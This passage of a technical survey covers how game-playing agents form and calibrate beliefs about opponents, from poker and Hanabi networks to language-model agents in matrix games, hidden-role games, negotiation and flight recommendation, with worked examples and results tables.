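Limited data and capacity cause errors with familiar opponents too. Long histories are the hardest case, because there are so many that each one appears rarely or never in training. The network has to generalise from similar histories, but these may require different beliefs.

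The player's own policy can also drift from the one that generated the training data. Her action probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, so changing her policy doesn't change the correct posterior after a given history, but it does change which histories she reaches. If the network was trained on games in which she always folded to big bets, it was never trained on the cards that a call would have revealed.

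Finally, many designs compress the belief into a single vector before another network chooses an action, which can lose information. A vector that keeps only the mean of q is enough for choosing a reply in a single hand, but not for the next update or for judging the value of exploring. Predicting each hidden card separately also loses information. If exactly one of two hidden cards is playable, a network that gives each an independent probability of 0.5 implies a 25% chance that both are.

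### Three measures and what they miss

Log loss and the Brier score are two ways to score a belief. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The exact posterior minimises the expected value of both scores. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more severely and is infinite if the network gave the truth a probability of zero.

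Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. To compute it, the designer groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group.

The king-jack game shows why no single measure is enough. The table compares four beliefs after two hands, again with 60% bluffers. Two big bets occur in 70% of matches. The payoff is the player's average in the third hand, when she calls big bets only if her probability for the bluffing type exceeds 5/6:

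| Belief | After two big bets | After any small bet | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.857 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.086 | 0 | -0.30 |
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0 | -0.40 |
| Slightly too low | 0.82 | 0 | 0.291 | 0.087 | 0.026 | -0.40 |
| Too high after a small bet | 0.857 | 0.30 | 0.394 | 0.113 | 0.090 | -0.30 |

The base-rate model is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the opponents are bluffers, but it ignores everything they do. A player using it folds to big bets for the whole match. By the sixth hand, a player using the exact posterior earns an average of $0.14, while one using the base rate still loses $0.40. Log loss and the Brier score both detect this problem, but calibration error does not.

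They do not expose the problem in the third row. That model's log loss is only 0.004 above the minimum, but its one error moves the belief from just above 5/6 to just below it. The player therefore folds when she should call, and earns no more than she would using the base rate. The model in the last row has much worse scores but costs her nothing, because folding is correct whether she gives the bluffing type a probability of 0 or 0.30.

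The loss from one such mistake is limited in the king-jack game, as it is for a small error in q. It would grow in proportion to the size of the bets.

### A checking procedure

Before choosing a measure, the designer has to choose the right quantity to predict. In the king-jack game with hidden cards, a network can predict the opponent's next bet perfectly without knowing how he divides his big bets between kings and jacks. Here the designer should test the predicted chance of a jack behind a big bet, because that is what the player's decision depends on. The check can then go through five steps:

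1. Hold out whole opponents. If the designer only holds out hands, the test will contain the same opponents as the training data. Some held-out opponents should also come from a different source, such as another training method.
2. Measure calibration separately for short and long histories. Suppose the network often gives the bluffing type 0.9, and is right 80% of the time after short histories and always after long ones. With equal numbers of each, the pooled calibration error is zero. But after the short histories the player calls when she should fold, which costs her $0.20 per hand.
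3. Compare the network with the exact posterior in a game small enough to compute it. Average log loss mixes the network's errors with uncertainty that no model could remove. Subtracting the exact posterior's loss leaves only the errors.
4. Measure the payoff. The designer computes the best reply to the network's belief, to the exact posterior and to the base rate, then plays all three against the same opponents with the same cards.
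5. Repeat the check whenever the player's policy changes, using games that the new policy has generated.

The test needs many matches as well as many hands, because all the hands in one match share an opponent. To estimate a frequency near 85% to within two percentage points, with about 95% confidence, the designer needs roughly 1,300 matches in that group alone. Most of the matches should be used to test forecasts close to a decision threshold.

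### Learned beliefs in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about colour or rank, and try to play cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. Hints are scarce, so good players attach extra meanings to them. For example, a hint about green might also mean that the rightmost card is safe to play. Players need to form beliefs about their own hands, and those beliefs depend on how their partners choose hints.

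Early work computed this belief with an approximate Bayesian update. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mixed in 1% of a simpler belief for stability. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) replaced the update with a network, trained by log loss on new games continuously generated by two copies of one fixed policy. The network predicts the hand one card at a time, based on the earlier cards, which preserves the dependencies between cards.

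Their program uses the belief to look ahead. At each turn it samples possible hands, simulates the results of each action, and departs from the fixed policy only if another action looks better by at least 0.05 points. The table gives average scores over 5,000 games and the time per game:

| Cards per hand | Fixed policy | Search with exact belief | Search with learned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 seconds) | 24.48 (47 seconds) |
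| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 24.76 (42 seconds) |
| 7, with fewer hints | 23.67 | Ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 seconds) |

In the standard game, the learned belief produced about nine-tenths of the improvement that the exact belief did. Hu and colleagues also compared log losses over 1,000 games. The learned belief did considerably better than a belief based only on the rules and the literal content of hints, but worse than the exact belief, especially late in the game. The true gap between the learned and exact beliefs may be larger than they measured, because they scored the exact belief on each card separately, while the network could use the true identities of earlier cards when it predicted later ones.

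Two further results suggest that the belief model works less well when play moves away from its training data. When both partners searched, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34, because each partner's belief assumed that the other still followed the fixed policy. Scores were also slightly lower when the program simulated each game to its end than when it stopped after 16 steps and estimated the rest. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer simulations led to situations that were rare in the network's training data. The network failed to produce enough legal hands in 0.1% of those games, compared with 0.0083% with the shorter simulations.

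All of these games used a partner that the network had been trained on. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, tested unfamiliar partners. They used thirteen policies trained with the same method, SAD, from different random starts. Each averaged about 24 points with a copy of itself, but pairs of different policies averaged 6.26 because the policies had developed different conventions for hints. They also used twelve policies trained with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions.

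Muglich and colleagues trained belief networks on the games of one, six or twelve policies, then tested them on policies they had left out. The networks trained on several policies predicted the hidden cards nearly as well as a network trained on the test policy itself. The researchers then trained an agent to play with six of the policies, with or without the belief network's internal summary as an extra input, and paired it with the remaining policies:

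| Pairing | SAD policies | Other-Play policies |
|---|---|---|
| Two different policies | 6.26 | 16.88 |
| Agent trained with six partners | 10.29 | 17.49 |
| The same, with the belief network | 12.36 | 18.30 |
| The same, with belief network and search | 12.47 | 18.41 |
| Policy with a copy of itself | 23.97 | 23.1 |

The belief network clearly helped with the SAD policies, but the evidence that it helped with Other-Play was weaker. Even with a belief almost as accurate as a specialised one, the agent scored only about half of what the SAD policies score when paired with copies of themselves. A likely reason is that the agent can learn to interpret its partner's hints, but the partner still misinterprets the agent's hints, and better calibration would not fix that.

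### Does the belief account for the payoff?

Programs with opponent models often beat programs without them, but their beliefs about the opponent may not be the reason. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested this in a game where two agents compete for food on a foggy grid. A transformer takes partial observations of the opponent and outputs a heatmap of where it is probably heading. A second network receives the heatmap as an extra layer of the map and chooses the moves. When the researchers trained both networks from scratch together, the early heatmaps were useless, so the second network learned to ignore them and rarely started using them later. The researchers therefore trained the transformer first.

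After training, they replaced the heatmap with zeros to see how much the agent depended on it. The table gives its advantage, in items of food per game, over an agent trained without a heatmap. The opponent is the one both agents trained against, and the map holds seven items:

| Training | Fog | Advantage | Advantage with heatmap zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Thick | 0.64 | -0.47 |
| Stable | Thin | 0.41 | -0.07 |
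| Unstable | Thick | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Unstable | Thin | 1.50 | 0.84 |

In the unstable setting, the learning method credits each move with only one step of reward and estimates the rest, and some agents without a heatmap barely learned to play. Much of the heatmap's benefit in this setting came during training, and it remained when the agent could no longer see a prediction. On a map with denser food and thick fog, zeroing the heatmap reduced the advantage only from 0.57 to 0.53. A reader who saw only the payoffs would have credited all of this benefit to the belief.

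Where training was stable, the advantage depended on the heatmap. The advantage was largest in thick fog and almost disappeared against an opponent who headed for whatever food was nearest the agent. Petran and Edelkamp argue that predicting such an opponent adds little, since the agent already knows where it is. They used only three training runs per setting, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. They acknowledge that zeros are an abnormal input, so they may do harm in addition to removing information. Substituting a heatmap from a different match would be a fairer test.

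The heatmap isn't a calibrated posterior. To make training easier, the researchers blurred each correct answer over neighbouring squares, and a network that minimises its loss on blurred answers learns a blurred posterior. By their formula, even if the network can predict the opponent's destination perfectly, it should end up giving that square only about 32%. The blur is harmless if the second network learns to account for it, but a player could not use the numbers directly to calculate an expected payoff.

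Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained one transformer both to predict the opponent's actions and to choose its own in Leduc hold'em. The training opponents were 50 distorted versions of an equilibrium strategy. Against twelve new opponents made the same way, the transformer won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did with the same cards. Most of this gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. The average gain over the other eleven was 0.041. It lost 0.171 against a moderate version of an opponent who calls too often, and the researchers suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

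They conclude that accurate modelling is not enough, because the program must also learn how to respond. That may be right, but they did not measure how accurate the model was. Its log loss fell from 1.10, the loss from giving three actions equal probability, to about 0.59. Some of the remaining loss comes from the opponents' random choices, which no model could predict. Leduc hold'em is small enough to compute the exact posterior over the 50 training opponents, and comparing the model's predictions with those from the posterior would show how much of the 0.59 was error. Playing a Bayesian best response to the model's predictions would then show whether the program lost to the frequent caller because its belief was wrong or because it responded poorly to that belief.

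### Switching between exploiting and playing safe

A player who doubts her belief can switch to a safe strategy whenever exploitation goes badly. Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) built a program that does this, called GSCU, in *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*. Before the match, GSCU learns to describe any opponent's policy by a short vector and trains one response network that takes this vector as input. During the match, it updates a posterior over the vector, so it doesn't have to decide which of a few types it faces. Before each game, it chooses between this "greedy" response and a fixed conservative policy.

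GSCU chooses between its two options with a bandit algorithm, which favours whichever has earned more but keeps trying the other. Despite the paper's title, the choice does not depend on how sure the posterior is, so an overconfident belief can't keep the program exploiting if the results are poor. Fu and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much more the best single policy would have earned over all the games. They prove a better regret bound for GSCU than for always using either option. Their tests in Kuhn poker and a pursuit game included familiar, unfamiliar, mixed and adaptive opponents, and they report that GSCU outperformed earlier methods. *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* follows the same design and also proves a regret bound.

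Switching strategies based on results avoids the need for calibration, but it is slow when luck has a large effect on each hand. Suppose the king-jack player sees her winnings after each hand and wants to know whether calling every big bet beats the equilibrium strategy's -0.75. Against an honest opponent, calling loses 4.50 per hand, and the difference exceeds two standard errors after about 12 hands of calling. Against a constant bluffer, calling gains 0.75 more than equilibrium, but each hand wins or loses $11, so the difference takes about 860 hands to reach two standard errors. In a match of 200 hands, she would soon stop calling against the honest opponent, but she couldn't confirm that calling works against the bluffer.

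A player who follows a rule based on the belief's confidence can act much sooner. In the two-type example, she starts calling after two big bets. But a miscalibrated network can make her switch at the wrong time.

StratFormer learns the compromise during training instead of switching between two policies. For each training opponent, Caen and colleagues mixed two goals, imitating the equilibrium and playing the best response. The weight on imitation was 0.35 for an opponent who played the equilibrium, and fell to zero for one with an exploitability of 0.40 or more. During a match, the program has to infer from the opponent's play how far to depart from the equilibrium, and nothing separately checks the result.

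The StratFormer paper describes its model as nearly as safe as an equilibrium player because, against an equilibrium opponent, it lost only 0.050 per hand more than an equilibrium player did. But an equilibrium opponent does not punish most mistakes. In the king-jack game, calling every big bet earns exactly the value of the game against the equilibrium opponent, even though that strategy has an exploitability of 3.75. To establish safety, the researchers would have to compute the best response to StratFormer itself, or check each strategy before using it, as Li and Huang do.

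### Ensembles, recalibration and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, often from different random starts, whose predictions the designer averages. The averaged prediction's log loss is never higher than the networks' average log loss. Disagreement among the networks can also be a sign that the history is unfamiliar. Suppose three networks assign the bluffing type probabilities of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 after two big bets. Their average is 0.857, so the player calls. If she instead treats the whole range from 0.81 to 0.90 as an ambiguity set, the set includes 5/6, and she calls only a quarter of big bets.

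The range is not guaranteed to be right, because all three networks learned from the same opponents and may make the same mistake about a new one. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an opponent model called UAOM that separates uncertainty due to randomness in the opponent's play from uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned. Only the second kind is a reason to distrust the model. If all the networks predict that an opponent bluffs half the time, his next action is uncertain, but their estimate of his strategy is not.

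Recalibration adjusts a trained network's probabilities using held-out matches. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a constant. If a network doubles the correct log odds, it outputs 0.90 where the true frequency is 0.75. Dividing the log odds by two turns odds of 9 into odds of 3 and restores 0.75. This takes little compute, and a similar correction would repair the belief in the table that was slightly too low after two big bets. It can't improve the base-rate model, which gives every opponent the same probability and so has no information that distinguishes them. The correction also works only to the extent that the held-out opponents resemble the next one.

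Conformal prediction replaces a single forecast with a set of possible answers. The designer records how much probability the network gave to the true type in each held-out match, then sets a cutoff that the true type would have passed in, say, 85% of those matches. In a new match, the set contains every type whose probability passes the cutoff. If the new match comes from the same population as the held-out ones, the set contains the true type with at least about 85% probability, even if the network is badly calibrated.

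But the guarantee is an average over matches. With the exact posterior after two hands, the method lists only the bluffing type after two big bets and only the honest type after any small bet. The set contains the true type 90% of the time, which is above the target. That rate is 100% for bluffers but 75% for honest opponents, because a quarter of them open with two big bets. Against those opponents, calling costs the player $5 more per hand than folding.

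A conformal set also gives no probabilities, so she can't use it to compute a Bayesian best response. It is better suited to a worst-case response over the types in the set, and a poor network then costs her money by making the sets too large. If she changes her policy and the opponent reacts, or she meets opponents from another population, the new matches won't resemble the held-out ones and the 85% no longer applies.

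## Beliefs about opponents in language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It can output its next action in a game when given the rules and history as text, so developers use language models as agents in games, negotiations and other strategic tasks.

A tester can ask a language model to state its belief about an opponent, look for the belief in the model's internal activations, or infer it from the model's actions, and these methods can give different results. A network trained to output a posterior has only that one belief to check.

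### Four beliefs that can differ

The stated belief is the model's answer to a question about the opponent that the tester adds to the history. If the tester can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, those probabilities can serve as the belief. Otherwise the model has to write out its probabilities in its answer.

The internal belief is what a simple statistical model, called a probe, can read from the network's activations just before the agent acts. The tester trains the probe on many games in which the hidden fact is known. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that fact, but not that the agent uses it.

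The acted-on belief is a belief about the opponent that would make the model's action the best choice. A single action only narrows down which belief that is. The correct posterior is the belief that Bayes' rule gives for the true prior and opponent types.

A tester can use the king-jack game to measure the belief an agent acts on. Suppose an agent has seen one big bet and correctly states a probability of 0.75 that its opponent is the bluffing type. The tester replays the same history several times, changing only the size of the next big bet. If the bet is b dollars, and each type would make it with the same cards as before, calling is right when the probability of the bluffing type exceeds b/(b + 2). An agent that acts on 0.75 calls bets below $6 and folds to larger ones. An agent that acts as if the opponent is certainly the bluffing type calls bets of every size, even though it states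 the same 0.75.

### Updating against an exact standard

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task small enough that the correct posterior can be computed. The task concerns a user's preferences, not a rival's strategy, and the user has no reason to mislead the model.

In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user has a strong or weak preference in either direction on each feature, or none, which gives 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. They compared it with a program that starts from a uniform prior over the users and applies Bayes' rule exactly:

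| | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the models improved little after the first round. Gemma was still right only 37% of the time after thirty rounds, compared with 33% for guessing, and asking it to reason step by step raised its score only to 39%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that without specific training, models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

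Such a rule is a prior that never changes. It worked fairly well when Qiu and colleagues had 500 people choose flights according to their own preferences, because many people want cheap flights. The untrained models started well with these users but did not improve as the users made more choices.

### Repeated matrix games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured stated, internal and acted-on beliefs in the same games. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models whose activations can be inspected.

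In the simplest game, both players choose A or B, and the opponent picks A with a fixed probability. The researchers simulated up to 30 rounds, showed the model the payoffs and the history, and asked for its next action. The probes' estimates of the opponent's strategy were more accurate than the models' own stated estimates. Across three kinds of game, the internal belief was more accurate than the stated one for four of the five hidden facts tested.

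The models did not make good use of either belief. In 1,000 games with random payoffs, a best response to the internal belief earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. The size of the gain is more informative, because that share includes very small gains: a model that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 can still improve. Llama's own play covered 34% of the gap between random play and a perfect response to the opponent's true strategy, while a best response to its internal belief would have covered about 97%.

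The probe result does not quite show that Llama formed a good belief and then ignored it, because the probe may have computed part of the estimate. Estimating the opponent's strategy requires little more than counting their actions, and a linear predictor trained on the raw history did almost as well as the probe. The models' stated beliefs are better evidence because they involve no probe, and the models would also have earned more by responding to them.

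Sobotka and colleagues then changed the model's activations directly, pushing them towards a different belief about the opponent. In about 70% of trials, the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it would have had with that belief, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The internal belief therefore affects the action, but only weakly.

Part of the problem was Llama's preference for the label A, which had nothing to do with opponents. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but the probability was lower and varied widely when it was labelled B. The preference for A persisted even when the researchers listed B first. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

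### Identifying a type and reacting to new evidence

In another test, the prompt described two possible types of opponent and the model had to work out which type it faced. When the types differed only in how often they played A, probes on the two larger models identified the correct type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate habits for "red" and "blue" rounds. It stayed level or fell further when the model had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs.

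The probes' accuracy should be compared with an upper limit, because even a perfect reasoner can't always identify the opponent's type. In one of the example prompts, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. If both types are equally likely, Bayes' rule picks the right one after eight rounds only about 85% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues compared the probes with random guessing and with the most common answer, but not with this limit.

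They used Bayes' rule to judge the updates, comparing the change in the model's log odds in each round with the change the rule requires. They measured both the correlation between these changes and the slope, which shows whether the model's changes are the right size. In the early rounds, Llama's internal belief moved by about the right amount. By round 10, the correlation for internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the changes had become too small. A player with this fault adapts slowly to late evidence.

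The measure does not test whether the belief itself is right. In the king-jack game, one big bet should raise the probability of the bluffing type from 0.60 to 0.75, which doubles the odds. A model that moves from 0.20 to 0.33 also doubles the odds, so its update is perfect by this measure even though both probabilities are wrong.

The researchers also tried to recover the opponent's actions in individual rounds from Llama's activations at round 15. The first and last actions were the easiest to recover and the middle ones the hardest, so they found no sign that Llama neglects early evidence. They suggest that an opponent could exploit this pattern by behaving well at the beginning and end and cheating in between. This is a conjecture, because an action that is hard to recover can still have affected Llama's belief.

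### Good play with a poor belief

An agent can also act well without a clear belief about its opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time in the hardest version of their type test, where the type was least readable from Llama's activations. They suggest that Llama responded directly to the payoffs and the opponent's past actions, without working out the type.

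*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's belief about its opponent through its written reasoning in games where players repeatedly cooperate or defect. When the opponent acted at random, the model recognized this only 26% of the time, but it still gave the best action a probability of 0.87. The best action against such an opponent is always to defect, which the model already preferred when it was unsure.

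The same habit hurt it against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. In almost half of those rounds, it ended with the wrong model of the opponent. When it identified the strategy correctly, it learned to cooperate. The mistake is hard to correct if the player keeps defecting, because tit-for-tat then defects every time too, just like an opponent who never cooperates. The player has to try cooperating to tell the two apart.

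### Poker

Sobotka and colleagues also had three copies of a model play a simplified poker game with 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The hidden fact was an opponent's card, not its strategy. To find out how strong the evidence in each bet was, they queried the opponent's own model for how likely it would be to make that bet with each possible card. This is a convenient way to get the likelihoods because the opponent's model can be queried directly.

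The correlation with these Bayesian updates fell below half its initial value by the third turn. However, the updates are a slightly inexact standard, because their likelihoods treat an opponent's bet as a random choice. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so a bet rules out any card with which another action would have been more likely. The likelihoods therefore understate the strength of the evidence.

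Other poker tests make it easier to update beliefs about an opponent. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten models each play 20,000 hands against every other model, for 900,000 hands in all. Each model sees the full history of earlier hands. To speed up learning, the organisers reveal both players' cards after every hand, even after a fold. Revealing the cards also removes the folding trap and the need to weigh the hands an opponent might have held, so a model that adapts well in this tournament may still fail when folded cards stay hidden.

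The models are instructed to play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits. Winnings alone can't show whether a model is exploiting its opponents, because it could win with a strong default strategy without having learned anything about them.

The best action for a given belief also depends on the agent's goal. In the Kuhn poker prompt used for *EpiAgent* (2026), the player with the most chips after five rounds wins. An agent that is behind before the last round should take a gamble that loses chips on average if it offers the best chance of finishing ahead. A tester who judged that action by average winnings would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored its belief.

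### Hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, players have secret identities that everyone learns at the end, so a tester can score each player's suspicions against the truth.

Sobotka and colleagues used The Chameleon, a game in which four players see a list of 16 words and all but one, the chameleon, know which word is the secret one. Each player gives a one-word clue, then all vote on who the chameleon is. A player who knows the word starts with a probability of 1/3 that each of the other three is the chameleon. Suppose one of them gives a vague clue that a chameleon would be three times as likely to give as an informed player. If the other clues are neutral, the probability for that player rises to 3/5, and the probability for each of the other two falls to 1/5.

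The difficult part is estimating the probability of each clue. A chameleon who speaks last has heard three clues and can imitate them, so the same word is weaker evidence from the last speaker than from the first. The researchers again asked the speaker's own model for these probabilities, once as the chameleon and once as an informed player.

Probes identified the chameleon more accurately than the models' statements did. For the secret word, the models' statements were more accurate, but the researchers could not train an ordinary probe for that question and used a cruder method. By the third clue, the correlation between the models' updates about the chameleon and Bayesian updates had fallen to less than half its initial value.

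In games where several players have hidden roles, such as Werewolf and Avalon, an agent needs a belief about combinations of roles. Suppose a villager in a seven-player game of Werewolf knows that two of the other six are werewolves. There are 15 equally likely pairs, so each player has a 1/3 probability of being a werewolf. If the villager learns that one player is a werewolf, the probability for each of the others should fall to 1/5. An agent that tracks a separate probability for each player leaves the others at 1/3. A tester who asks about one player at a time at the start of the game will not notice this error.

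### Negotiation

In a negotiation, the hidden type is usually what the other side cares about most, or the worst deal they would accept. The flight task is similar to working out what the other side cares about most, because the model infers the simulated user's priorities from their choices. But a negotiator may reject a good offer in the hope of a better one, while the simulated user always picks the preferred flight.

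A negotiating agent needs more than a single estimate of the other side's lowest acceptable price. For example, a buyer values an item at $100, and the seller's lowest acceptable price is $50 with probability 0.6 and $80 with probability 0.4. If the buyer can make only one offer, offering $50 has a 0.6 probability of gaining $50, or $30 on average, while offering $80 is always accepted and gains $20.

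An agent might summarise this belief as "the seller's limit is about $62", the average of the two limits. But an offer of $62 succeeds only with the first type of seller, who would have taken $50, so it gains just $22.80 on average. The theorem that the mean is enough for choosing a reply still holds, because it averages the seller's strategies (the probability of accepting each offer), not the price limits behind them.

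An agent's updated belief about a seller depends on how it expects sellers to behave. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and believes there is a 60% chance that the seller's minimum price is $50 and a 40% chance that it is $80. The buyer offers $50, the seller refuses, and the buyer may make one final offer. A naive agent assumes that a seller with a $50 minimum would have accepted, so it concludes that the minimum is $80 and offers $80. If such sellers refuse a first offer 60% of the time but accept a final one, the probability of a $50 minimum is still 0.36/0.76, or 47%. Repeating the $50 offer then gains $23.70 on average, compared with $20 for offering $80.

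### Asking for probabilities in the prompt

The simplest way to give a language-model agent a belief about its opponent is to prompt the model for one. The prompt contains the rules, the history and perhaps a list of opponent types, followed by instructions to judge the opponent, predict its next move and choose an action. *EpiAgent* uses a prompt of this form.

A model that writes out probabilities may still not use them correctly when it decides. Qiu and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma a description of the exact posterior over the user's preferences. The share of correct recommendations rose only from 37% to 38%, so Gemma failed to use the belief properly even when it didn't have to infer it.

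Many agents instead ask for a description of the opponent. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) mentions Agent-Pro, which models an opponent's style as, for example, aggressive or conservative. The paper's own method places the opponent's strategy in a defined space with a few features. A label such as "aggressive" works like a MAP estimate. In the king-jack game, an agent that notes "probably a bluffer" and acts on the note starts calling too soon.

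### Scoring hypotheses by their predictions

A language model can also generate the opponent types itself. It writes several hypotheses about the opponent, uses each to predict the opponent's next action, and raises the scores of those that predict correctly. The types don't have to be listed in advance, and a new hypothesis can replace one that keeps predicting wrongly.

The scoring rule determines whether the result is a belief. Suppose that under one hypothesis the king-jack opponent bluffs with 60% of his jacks, and under another he bluffs with all of them. Both predict a big bet as the most likely action in every hand. After 17 big bets and 3 small ones, both have predicted 17 of the 20 hands correctly, so counting correct predictions can't separate them, even though a single small bet proves the second false. The difference matters because the two hypotheses call for opposite replies.

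To compute a posterior, the agent has to get probabilities from each hypothesis and multiply them, as in Bayes' rule. It must also be careful when applying a new hypothesis to earlier hands, because the model may have written the hypothesis to fit them. If the prompt for the next action then includes only the highest-scoring hypothesis, the agent is again acting on a single guess.

### Handing the calculation to a program

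In a hybrid design, the language model reads the text and an ordinary program computes the belief update, the decision or both.

Qiu and colleagues moved only the decision. After the last round, they asked the model to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5 and took its probabilities for the five ratings. A program combined them into a distribution over users and chose a flight by the same rule as the exact Bayesian program. The table compares its choices with the model's own:

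| Model | Model chooses | Program chooses from stated belief | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |
| Human participants | 47% | 45% | 42% |

For four of the five models, the program used the stated belief better than the model did. Two unrelated choices among three flights would agree a third of the time, so for Llama and Qwen the stated belief is almost useless for predicting what the model will recommend.

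In this design the program decides using a full distribution, but the language model still has to form that distribution. When the researchers gave Gemma the exact posterior in words and then asked for its ratings, the program's choices improved from 48% to 62% correct. The exact program scores 81% with the same posterior, which means that much of the information was lost between the prompt and Gemma's ratings. The program also treats the four preferences as independent, which can discard links between them.

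The program can also handle the update. The model translates each event into a form the program can use, and the program applies Bayes' rule. The model may also have to estimate the likelihoods, and small errors can then change a decision. In the king-jack game, a big bet is twice as likely from the bluffing type. If the model estimates the ratio as 1.8, the program's probability for the bluffing type after two big bets is 0.829 instead of 0.857. That is just below the 5/6 needed to call, so the agent folds when it should call.

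Qiu and colleagues note that such programs are easier to interpret but work only when someone can write down the structure of the problem. This is feasible for a small card game or a choice between flights described by four features, but difficult for an open-ended conversation.

### Training on Bayesian play

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Qiu and colleagues recorded ten five-round sessions between each simulated user and their Bayesian program, 6,240 in all, and trained three small models to give the program's recommendations. For comparison, they trained the same models on the flights the users actually wanted. The table shows accuracy after five rounds:

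| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model learns more from a Bayesian program's recommendations, even though they are often wrong, than from correct answers. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, so the model can't learn to predict it reliably. The program recommends what the evidence so far supports. With unlimited data, both kinds of training should lead to similar recommendations, because a model trained on correct answers would learn how often each one follows a given history. But the researchers saw no significant improvement when they used more examples.

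The skill carried over to tasks the models had not been trained on. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% in recommending hotels, and from 54% to 73% in a shopping task with real products. With human users, the trained models did better than the exact Bayesian program. People did not always choose in line with their stated preferences, but the program assumed they would.

A trained model does not use an explicit distribution to make its decision. It has learned to make the choices of a program that does, and a tester can judge its belief only from what it says and does. For Gemma and Llama, the stated beliefs improved along with the choices, and the two agreed 81% of the time. Qwen's choices improved by 31 percentage points, but choices based on its stated beliefs stayed near 35% correct, so a tester who only asked for its beliefs would have concluded that the training had failed.

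### A causal graph of the opponent

SOM, the method of Cao and colleagues, builds a diagram of how the opponent decides. The diagram is a structural causal model, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable depends on those that point to it. SOM works in a loop:

1. It starts with arrows from everything observable to the opponent's action.
2. After each action, a language model writes an explanation of why the opponent may have chosen it. A second step extracts possible intermediate causes, such as what the opponent expected others to do.
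3. SOM merges causes that mean the same thing, counts how often each one recurs, and keeps only the most frequent.
4. To predict the next action, the language model works along the arrows and fills in one variable at a time. It is shown similar examples from earlier rounds against the same opponent.
5. If the prediction turns out to be correct, SOM stores the reasoning steps as new examples.
6. The agent chooses its own action in response to the predicted one.

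SOM bases its decision on a single predicted action, so it responds to a point estimate however detailed its graph is. Suppose a rival in an auction will bid 10 with probability 0.6 and 30 with probability 0.4. An agent that receives only the prediction "10" bids 11 and loses with probability 0.4. If losing would eliminate the agent, it should bid 31.

Cao and colleagues tested SOM mainly with GPT-4o. In one game, each player chooses a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. SOM won 53% of the time on average across seven kinds of opponent. The next best method, which has the model reason about what others believe about each other, won 45%. In an auction for water, SOM survived 7.8 rounds on average, and the same method survived 7.1. SOM also won more often than the other methods in Undercover, a hidden-role game, but the researchers reported only wins there,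 not how accurate its beliefs about roles were.

They also added SOM's parts one at a time in the number game, against an opponent that reasons step by step:

| Version | Prediction error | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a fixed graph | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate causes | 27.1% | 51% |
| With pruning of rare causes | 26.9% | 54% |
| With stored examples | 25.3% | 61% |

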